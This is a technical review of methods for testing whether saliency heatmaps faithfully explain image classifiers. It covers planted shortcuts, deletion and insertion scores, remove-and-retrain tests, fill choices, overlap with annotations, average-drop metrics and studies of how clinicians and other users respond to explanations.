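Developers of new models still use the older form of the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a vision transformer that produces its own patch-level heatmaps, and tests it by randomising the weights from the deepest layers towards the shallower ones. The heatmaps changed a lot, which the paper takes as a sign that the marked regions are what the model actually sees. The result shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, since noisy heatmaps would have changed at least as much.

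### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut in the training images, unlike randomisation, lets a tester know where a faithful heatmap should be high. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from a child before puberty. For other networks, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

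Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so they checked. For images without the tag that the network had not assigned to the tag's class $j$, they added the tag and measured how often the answer switched to $j$:

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{class}(x+\text{tag})=j \,\bigm|\, \text{class}(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if it was above 0.85, and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut.

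They then used SSIM to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise score below 0.00023. SmoothGrad, which appears in the table, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
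|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods marked the tag when the network ignored it as well as when the network relied on it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the network used it. Taken alone, the columns for networks that rely on the tag look encouraging, especially for Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test. For dog breeds, however, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal in the normal networks than in those with the shortcut. Part of the similarity may come from the blank areas that most of these maps share. All four methods had trouble with the blurred background, which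 has no distinct object to mark.

The concept-based method TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms, but it too was poor at detecting the blur. A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It showed more images with the shortcut, as long as the user examined an input that contained it.

The results were worse for a shortcut that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the developer has only ordinary images, without the tag, and compared the heatmaps of networks with and without the shortcut. On the hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for both, with an SSIM of 0.75. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, so their maps did differ, but this would give a developer little warning. Two networks trained separately may differ anyway, the developer normally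 has just one of them, and no heatmap can mark a tag that isn't in the image. TCAV did not reveal the shortcut either, since its scores for the clinical concepts did not differ detectably between the two kinds of network.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave a median rating of 3 with each of the three types of explanation, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. Only participants who had been told about possible shortcuts and who used TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

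*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less bleak conclusion. It proposes a way to score all types of explainer on the same scale and argues that some may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. The two positions are partly compatible, because heatmaps could contain traces of a shortcut that a statistical comparison would detect but a person looking at one model would miss.

For the skin clinic, a planted ruler is still a useful test of an explainer. The test requires two copies of the classifier, one that relies on the ruler and one that was trained on images with rulers but does not use them, because an explainer that marks the ruler in both cannot show whether a classifier relies on it. An explainer that passes can confirm a suspected reliance on rulers, but it may still miss an unsuspected reliance on, say, the colour cast of one clinic's camera, which covers the whole image.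 The planted shortcuts were also unusually strong, as each could switch the answer for more than 85 per cent of images. Real shortcuts can be weaker, and those found in medical classifiers, described later, are more varied.

### Images built from parts

Researchers can also compose the images themselves instead of adding something to real ones. Yona and Greenfeld drew a rectangle, a circle or nothing beside each MNIST digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy, and plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation each marked the object that the network was trained to classify. In a harder version, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair as espresso. The heatmaps for a network with about 77 per cent accuracy marked the espresso, while those for a random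 network marked both photographs.

These results rest on example images, without scores. The correct explanation is also not fully certain, because the designers know which object determines the label but not exactly how the network finds it. A network might recognise the baboon and use it to work out which half to ignore. A faithful heatmap would then mark the baboon too, and a tester would wrongly count that as an error. The network is also only 77 per cent accurate, so some of its answers must depend on something other than the intended object.

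*FunnyBirds*, a 2023 benchmark by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, derives the correct explanation from the network's behaviour instead. Its images are computer-generated birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Researchers can remove one part, render the scene again and measure how much the network's score changes. The change shows how important that part is, and the explanation should match it. Rendering also avoids the problem of what to put in place of removed pixels, because the background behind a missing wing looks as it should. The benchmark converts different kinds of explanation into part importances, so the same test can evaluate both heatmaps and prototype models. Hesse and colleagues used it to compare 24 combinations of models and explanation methods.

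Removing a part cleanly doesn't determine how to divide an effect that several parts produce together, so a benchmark that removes one part at a time still favours methods that do the same. Results on cartoon birds also may not carry over to X-rays, where the evidence may be a faint texture rather than a part that someone can name and remove.

### Stability

Other experiments make a change that should not affect the explanation. If two images look identical and get the same score, most users would expect the same heatmap. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others in which an adversary altered an image's heatmap by making imperceptible changes to the image. Someone who controls the model can also alter it so that its explanations mislead while its predictions stay the same.

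Small changes can have this effect because a network's gradient can change abruptly where its score doesn't. In the earlier example with the ruler's contrast $t$, the score of model $Q$ rises until $t=0.8$ and then falls. Its gradient is 0.625 at $t=0.79$ and −0.5 at $t=0.81$, although the scores are 0.594 and 0.595. The gradient map therefore shows the ruler raising the score in one photograph and lowering it in the other, even though nobody could tell the two photographs apart. Integrated Gradients attributes almost the same amount to the ruler in both, 0.494 and 0.495.

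The unstable gradient is accurate here, because the model responds differently on the two sides of the bend. SmoothGrad would average the two slopes to about 0.06, which would imply that small changes in contrast hardly matter, when in fact they matter on both sides. Instability is therefore a reason to distrust the conclusions a user might draw from a heatmap, but it doesn't prove that the heatmap is unfaithful.

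Concept scores can be unstable as well. In their audit of explanations for retinal photographs, Mollapour and colleagues found that a vision-language model's concept scores were more stable than a segmentation model's under some image artefacts. However, their local model reproduced the segmentation model's behaviour better, explaining about 85 per cent of the variation in its concept scores. Choosing a system for its stability alone could therefore have led to a different choice than selecting the one the audit could predict better.

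LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE sample at random, so they can produce different heatmaps for the same image. In the four-patch skin image, RISE gives the lesion 0.70 and the ruler 0.65 on average. With 100 masks, the random error in the difference between these scores has a standard deviation of about 0.064, so the ruler would rank above the lesion for roughly one random seed in five. With 1,000 masks, the standard deviation is 0.020, and this would happen for fewer than one seed in 100. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

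Mollapour and colleagues list several variants of LIME that aim to reduce this variation, including DLIME, which removes the randomness. Fixing the seed also makes the results of any of these methods repeatable, but it hides the sampling error without reducing it, so a tester should run the explainer with several seeds before choosing the number of samples.

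## Tests that remove the regions a heatmap marks

Testers of a deployed classifier have no correct heatmap to compare with, because nobody planted the evidence the classifier relies on. They can instead cover the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and record how the classifier's score changes. This removal test needs only the model, a few hundred images and their heatmaps, so a pipeline can run it on every new version. The result depends heavily on what is used to cover the regions.

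### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score, from Petsiuk and colleagues, takes five steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for class $c$ and rank the pixels or patches from most to least important.
2. Record the model's probability for $c$ on the complete image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patches with the fill and record the probability again.
4. Continue down the ranking until the fill covers the whole image.
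5. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If $s_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the area is approximately

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{K}\Bigl(\tfrac12 s_0+s_1+\dots+s_{K-1}+\tfrac12 s_K\Bigr)$$

A low score is good because it means the probability fell as soon as the top-ranked patches were removed. The insertion score starts from an image that is all fill and restores the patches in order of importance, and a high score is good.

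Suppose the scores for the skin image with a lesion, a ruler and two patches of plain skin came from filling the removed regions with black. The probability is 0.90 for the full image, 0.40 without the lesion, 0.50 without the ruler and 0.10 without both.

| Order of removal | Probability after 0 to 4 patches | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, ruler, skin, skin | 0.90, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.700 |
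| Ruler, lesion, skin, skin | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.675 |
| Lesion, skin, skin, ruler | 0.90, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.500 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 0.90, 0.68, 0.47, 0.28, 0.10 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

The Shapley values give the first order and the best score. The score depends only on the order, so a heatmap that gave the lesion 0.79 and the ruler 0.01 would score just as well. The misleading heatmap that assigned everything to the lesion leaves the other three patches tied at zero. It scores 0.425 if the software happens to remove the ruler last and 0.275 if the software removes it second. Ties are common in practice because Grad-CAM sets every negative cell to zero.

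*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps score better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, and that changing only the grid size of its own explainer improves one score and worsens the other. The paper argues for deletion because its curve starts at the real image, whereas insertion starts at a black image far from the real one. That argument holds only for the early part of the deletion curve, since a full run ends at the same black image. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies remove every pixel, but others stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent, and their scores are not comparable.

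### How the fill changes the result

The result can change if the tester blurs the patches instead of blacking them out. Blurring removes the ruler's fine markings but leaves a dark blob where the lesion was, so the model might still give 0.85 with the lesion blurred, 0.50 with the ruler blurred and 0.45 with both blurred. Removing the lesion first then scores 0.606, and removing the ruler first scores 0.519. The order that was better with black fill is now worse, although the model and the heatmaps are the same.

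Filling a patch with black removes everything in it, while blurring it removes the detail and keeps the colour. Either method is defensible, but both add something unlike the training data, and that may be why the score drops.

Petsiuk and colleagues knew of the problem and used a different fill for each score. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because restoring an oval region to a plain canvas can make a classifier predict "balloon". For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

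*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes how blacked-out pixels bias a model's predictions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a model can respond more to the pattern of the gaps than to what remains of the image. It also notes that this affects the natural baseline, which is to remove pixels in random order. Scattered gaps can disrupt predictions more than one compact gap, so a random order may get a good deletion score because of their pattern rather than the importance of the removed pixels.

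### Retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed one remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained a new network on the altered images, so that the fill would be familiar to it, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the new network could not find elsewhere.

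When pixels are removed at random, much of the drop in accuracy can come from the fill that replaces them. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. When 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

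They also tried both procedures on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which placed the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, which would have made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and began removing the informative ones.

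Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. The standard methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) all did worse than a random order at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

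ROAR trains a new model, which is a drawback for anyone who must explain a particular one. Suppose the skin classifier relies on rulers and a faithful heatmap marks them. Once the rulers are removed from the training set, a new network learns to recognise the lesions, accuracy hardly changes, and the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the explained one, and that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original model. Stable accuracy is much weaker evidence that the pixels did not matter, so ROAR's poor scores for gradient heatmaps do not prove that those heatmaps were unfaithful.

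Smoother heatmaps may also score better on the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, and found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of its own method. The gap closed after that method's heatmaps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD, a successor that needs less computation, have a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

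### Better fills, or none

ROAD (remove and debias) addresses a flaw in tests that retrain the classifier, which is that the shape and position of the removed region can reveal the correct answer. Suppose a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, and the tester replaces it with grey. The retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap fails the test. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a network on only the shapes of the removed regions. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one explainer, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on complete images.

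They express the problem in terms of mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For the class $C$, the shape of the removed region $M$ and the filled image $x'$,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is what the test measures. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second term is the class information leaked by the shape of the removed region. The third term can cancel this leak, but it is zero if the shape is obvious from the filled image, as it is when the region is filled with a constant colour.

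Rong and colleagues therefore use a fill that is hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

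They tested the fill by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. A good explainer should do well in both. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant colour and the classifier was retrained, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight explainers, with a rank correlation of −0.01. One explainer came last among its variants in one order and first in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other. Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

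A correlation of 0.61 leaves plenty of disagreement. Some of it may be legitimate, because an explainer can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. The test may also remove very little of the evidence when the gap is in the middle of a large lesion, because the fill gives the gap the colour of the surrounding lesion.

A vision transformer allows a more direct solution. Since it handles the image as a list of patch tokens, a tester can leave some out. One way, attention masking, adds a term to the attention formula:

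$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B\right),\qquad B_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ is removed}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When a transformer masks the removed patches, they get an attention weight of exactly zero, so no colour has to replace them. CNNs cannot do this, because their filters slide over the whole grid and need a number at every position. A masked image is still unfamiliar input for a transformer trained only on complete images, though *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that transformers suffer much less from missing regions than CNNs do.

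### Wafer maps: four models and their explainers

Jia and colleagues ran deletion tests on WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps in nine classes. They trained each of four models three times and used the explainer best suited to each model's design: Attention Rollout for the small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for the Swin transformer and two CNNs, DenseNet121 and ResNet18 with attention modules. They tested 198 images per training run, or 594 per model. They removed pixels in 20 steps by setting them to zero, the value of the background outside the wafer on these maps.

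Rollout on the vision transformer averaged 0.211. Grad-CAM averaged 0.432 on the Swin transformer, 0.495 on ResNet18 and 0.525 on DenseNet121. The vision transformer had the lowest score in eight of the nine classes. The exception was wafers covered almost entirely in defects, where any order of removal takes out defects first.

Jia and colleagues then took one training run of each model and varied the test.

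| Model and its explainer | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The random column gives the strongest evidence against Grad-CAM. On both CNNs, its ranking of the pixels was about as good as a random one, although these two models were the most accurate of the four. ResNet18's heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer. An engineer who saw only one or two heatmaps would probably not have noticed the repetition.

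RISE acts as a control because it treats all four models alike. Its scores for them are close together, which suggests that the large gaps in the first column come from the explainers and not from what the models learned. RISE also beat every other explainer, but this may be partly because it finds important regions by darkening parts of the image, as the test does.

The last column, which uses blur as the fill, reverses much of the order. ResNet18 has the best score, and the two transformers have the worst. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the model to recognise, which penalises a heatmap that marks the cluster precisely. That is plausible, but the scores come from different models, and some may simply tolerate blur better than others. Jia and colleagues report random orders only for zero fill, so Rollout's 0.693 with blur could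 still be much better than chance on its own model.

The same objection applies to the main result, because the comparison changes the model and the explainer together. A deletion score depends on the heatmap, the model's initial confidence and its reaction to the fill. Jia and colleagues tried to separate these effects in several ways. When they restricted the test to the 140 images that all four models classified correctly, the order did not change. Their tests of other explainers on the vision transformer are more informative. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than random, and the attention of the last layer alone averaged 0.367 over three runs. Because the model and the fill are the same, these results are good evidence that Rollout ranks this transformer's patches better than Grad-CAM does under zero fill, but they are of little help in deciding whether a factory should prefer a transformer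 to a CNN.

The pattern did not hold on other images. Jia and colleagues repeated the test on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products. Their models were pretrained on everyday images and only had to tell defective items from good ones. On 200 defective test images, Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on ResNet18, while RISE scored 0.886. Rollout on the vision transformer had the worst score of the four native pairings, 0.770. Finer grids did not consistently improve RISE, but Jia and colleagues did not vary the number of masks, and a finer grid normally needs more of them. The test shows that a result from one inspection task is a poor guide to the next, but with only one training run per model, it is unclear why the ranking changed.

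### Breast MRI: four fills on one model

Poolpol and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the fill. Their classifier, a vision transformer that processes an MRI volume slice by slice, labels each breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 cases for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Accuracy on the test cases was only 0.57, but the model separated malignant cases from the rest fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

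The tests removed patches in steps of 5 per cent, either by filling them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image, or by attention masking. All the heatmaps in the table are class-specific, and lower scores are better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
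| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black fill, Grad-CAM scores 0.008 better than a random order, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (0.338 to 0.356 and 0.348 to 0.363). HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random. A tester who used only black fill would conclude that none of these heatmaps was very useful. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.176 better than random, and the intervals are far apart.

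Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the columns, but the random order's score does. All the scores under black fill are close to one third, which is what a three-class model would give without any information, so a few black patches were probably enough to ruin the prediction wherever they were. The images had been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the black fill was −10, outside the range of any test image.

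Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed-intensity fills make explainers look similar to random masking and that attention masking is more reliable. Their figures support this for black fills and partly for white ones, but filling with the lowest intensity in the image separates Grad-CAM from random masking by 0.153, nearly as much as attention masking does. A fill within the image's normal range might be a reasonable substitute for CNNs, where attention masking is impossible, but one model and one task are not enough to be sure.

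Grad-CAM has an advantage over Attention Rollout because its maps are specific to a class. Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage by averaging each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score under attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while plain Attention Rollout scored 0.413. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage on this model therefore came from class information.

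They defend their use of a weak classifier by arguing that an explanation should be faithful to whatever the model does, right or wrong. That is correct in principle, but they acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the same explainers would perform best on a stronger model.

### Overlap with human annotations

Instead of removing anything, a tester can compare the heatmap with a region that a person has outlined. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the marked region $B$ and the outlined region $M$ share, divided by the area that they cover together:

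$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap M|}{|B\cup M|}$$

A simpler measure, the pointing game, counts a hit if the highest point of the heatmap lies inside the outline.

For the skin image, a dermatologist would outline the lesion. The misleading heatmap that marks only the lesion gets an IoU of 1. A faithful heatmap that marks the lesion and the ruler gets 0.5, if the patches are the same size. The misleading heatmap scores higher because overlap measures plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same objection with a photograph of a car. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a heatmap that marks the road is correct but scores lower for doing so.

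*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known medical example. It compared heatmaps from several methods with radiologists' outlines of disease. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but every method did worse than a radiologist. This result is directly relevant to a clinic that wants to use heatmaps to point out disease, but, as in the road example, it does not settle whether the heatmaps were unfaithful.

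Jia and colleagues measured both properties on the MVTec photographs. Rollout on the vision transformer had the highest IoU with the outlined defects, 0.244, but the worst deletion score of the native pairings. Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best deletion score but an IoU of only 0.133. The two measures agreed on the wafer maps, where Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.318 with the defect positions and none of the Grad-CAM maps exceeded 0.05.

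An overlap score also depends on the threshold that turns a heatmap into a marked region. Jia and colleagues set it at the median, so a heatmap without ties marks half the image. The IoU for a defect that covers 10 per cent of the image is then at most 0.20, however good the heatmap is. With large outlines, an uninformative heatmap can score high. If a lesion fills 60 per cent of an image, a heatmap that marks the whole image gets an IoU of 0.60.

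Overlap is more useful alongside a removal test than in place of one. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared two versions of a bird classifier, one of which had first learned to write captions. They scored removal and location separately, and one location measure was the share of the heatmap's total that fell on the background. Heatmaps for the version trained on captions put less weight on the background and more on annotated parts such as the beak, and that version's confidence also fell faster when the marked regions were removed. Because the removal test supports the heatmaps, the location scores are also evidence about the classifiers. For the skin image, the Shapley values put 44 per cent of the total on the ruler, which would be a reason to fix the classifier if a removal test confirmed the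 heatmap.

### Average drop

Another common score, average drop, multiplies the image by the heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and records how much confidence is lost. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for image $i$ and $o_i$ its probability for the multiplied image. Over $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{\max(0,\,p_i-o_i)}{p_i}$$

A low average drop is supposed to mean that the heatmap kept the parts of the image the model relies on. Testers often report average drop with average increase, the percentage of images for which the probability goes up.

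A heatmap can score well on both average drop and average increase by keeping almost the whole image. Suppose a heatmap is 1 at every pixel except one in the corner, where it is 0. Multiplying the image by this heatmap barely changes it, so the probability barely changes either. If the probability starts at 0.900 for every image, and removing the pixel raises it to 0.901 for half of them and lowers it to 0.899 for the rest, the average drop is about 0.06 per cent, which is close to perfect, and the average increase is 50 per cent. The heatmap gets these scores even though it is the same for every image and every class. A heatmap that marked only the lesion in the skin image would have a drop of 44 per cent.

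Researchers have built such a map, known as Fake-CAM, to expose the problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, average drop and average increase don't reliably detect it, but a third score, average gain, does:

$$\mathrm{AG}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{\max(0,\,o_i-p_i)}{1-p_i}$$

In the example above, the average gain is only 0.5 per cent, because tiny increases now count as tiny.

Their own results on everyday images include a case that looks suspicious. Grad-CAM class heatmaps for an older concept bottleneck model on a ResNet50 had an average drop of 0.63 per cent, far better than the 3.68 per cent of their new model. The average increase was similar, at 46.2 per cent for the older model and 48.1 per cent for the new one, but the average gain was only 0.65 per cent for the older model, against 13.6 per cent for the new one. A nearly uniform map would also produce a low drop, an increase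 near 50 per cent and almost no gain. The scores alone can't prove that the older model's maps were uniform, but ranking the two models by average drop would favour the one with the more doubtful heatmaps.

Average gain is also flawed, because a heatmap scores higher when it makes the model more confident than it was on the real image, and a cut-out shape can do that by accident, like the oval classified as a balloon. The uniform map is less of a problem for deletion, because the tester has to remove the whole image in some order. With nearly every pixel tied, that order is arbitrary, and the map would score about 0.479 on the skin image.

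### What a removal test has to report

A figure such as "deletion score 0.35" is meaningless without the settings behind it. For the skin classifier, a complete record might look like this:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and score | Version 4.2; softmax probability of the predicted class |
| Explainer | Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer, for the predicted class |
| Ties | Random order, with the seed recorded |
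| Removal | 14 by 14 patches, 5 per cent per step, up to 100 per cent |
| Fill | Average colour of the training images, and separately a blur of stated width |
| Reference | Five random orders per image for each fill |
| Images | 200 from the test set, equal numbers per class, with their identifiers |
| Result | Mean difference from random with its interval, and the curve for every image |

The test needs to specify the exact fill value and the stage at which the software applies it. Many pipelines rescale images so that the average colour becomes zero. A fill of zero is black if applied before that step and grey if applied after it.

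The random removal orders must use the same model and fill as the heatmap, since Grad-CAM's own score hardly differed between fills in the breast MRI study. A release gate should therefore set its threshold on the difference between the heatmap's score and the random score, not on the heatmap's score alone.

A report that gives an interval should state which variation it covers. Jia and colleagues report an interval of 0.192 to 0.231 for Rollout on the wafer maps, computed by resampling 594 measurements. They point out that the measurements come from only three training runs, so the interval describes the sampled images and doesn't predict the result of a fourth run. In an MLOps pipeline that retrains every month, variation between runs matters at least as much as variation between images.

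Storing the curve for every image lets others recompute the summary, which would be useful for both 2026 studies because each reports inconsistent scores. Jia and colleagues give the Swin transformer's score for the same training run as 0.432 in one table and 0.440 in another, and Poolpol and colleagues give one version of GMAR 0.412 and then 0.445 under attention masking. Neither difference affects the main findings, but a reader can't tell from the tables which figure is right.

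The test requires modest computation. Removing regions in the heatmap's order and in five random orders, with 21 forward passes per order, takes 126 passes for each image and fill. Testing 200 images with two fills takes 50,400 passes, about as many as RISE needs to produce 13 heatmaps with 4,000 masks each.

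## Studies of people who use the explanations

A removal test can show whether a heatmap reflects the classifier, but the requirement is meant to help people, such as a nurse who has to overrule a wrong score. To test whether explanations help, researchers have measured four outcomes: how much users say they trust or understand the system, whether they can predict its output for a new image, whether they can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones, and how accurately they make decisions together with the model.

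An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Someone who learns that the skin classifier gives any mole beside a ruler a higher malignancy score can predict its outputs better but should trust it less. A nurse who trusts the classifier completely will accept every output, and so will be exactly as accurate as the classifier, whatever the explanation.

### Reported trust and understanding

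An early argument for explanations was that they make a vision system easier to understand and predict, and so easier to trust. Meske and Bunde (2020), in *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction*, based this argument on a general model of trust in technology. But when they used LIME on two networks that detect malaria in blood cells, they found that the networks sometimes relied on irrelevant parts of the image, even when the answer was right. Those explanations would have given a doctor a reason to trust the networks less.

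Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which a total of 861 clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust directly, 24 found that explanations raised it. Most studies also found that clinicians considered the explanations understandable, but in one of the more reliable studies, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood the outputs better than they did.

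Users may also give up accuracy to get an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. That is a lot of accuracy to give up if the explanations don't help anyone catch mistakes.

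### Predicting the classifier's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood a model by having them predict its output, rather than asking them to rate their own understanding. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this process for a total of three rounds. During training, one group saw only the predictions, while others also saw heatmaps. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in an image, computed without the model. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests because they might have revealed the answer.

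The table shows how often participants predicted the output correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Task | No explanation | Map that ignores the model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

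The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM made this shortcut much easier to discover. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant improvements on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes, where half of the model's predictions were wrong.

Colin and colleagues argue that heatmaps sometimes fail to help because they show which part of an image the model used but not what it detected there. People can guess the model's rule when the heatmap marks snow, but not when it marks a fox's ears. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. This explanation is reasonable, but with only three tasks it is hard to separate the effect of that similarity from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

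### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues ran 19 online studies of Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations, with 50 participants in each study. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for a bird classifier, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones, so the heatmaps gave them very little help in telling the two apart.

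In the second task, participants saw four possible classes for one bird, each with its own heatmap but without its name, so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. They picked the correct class 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

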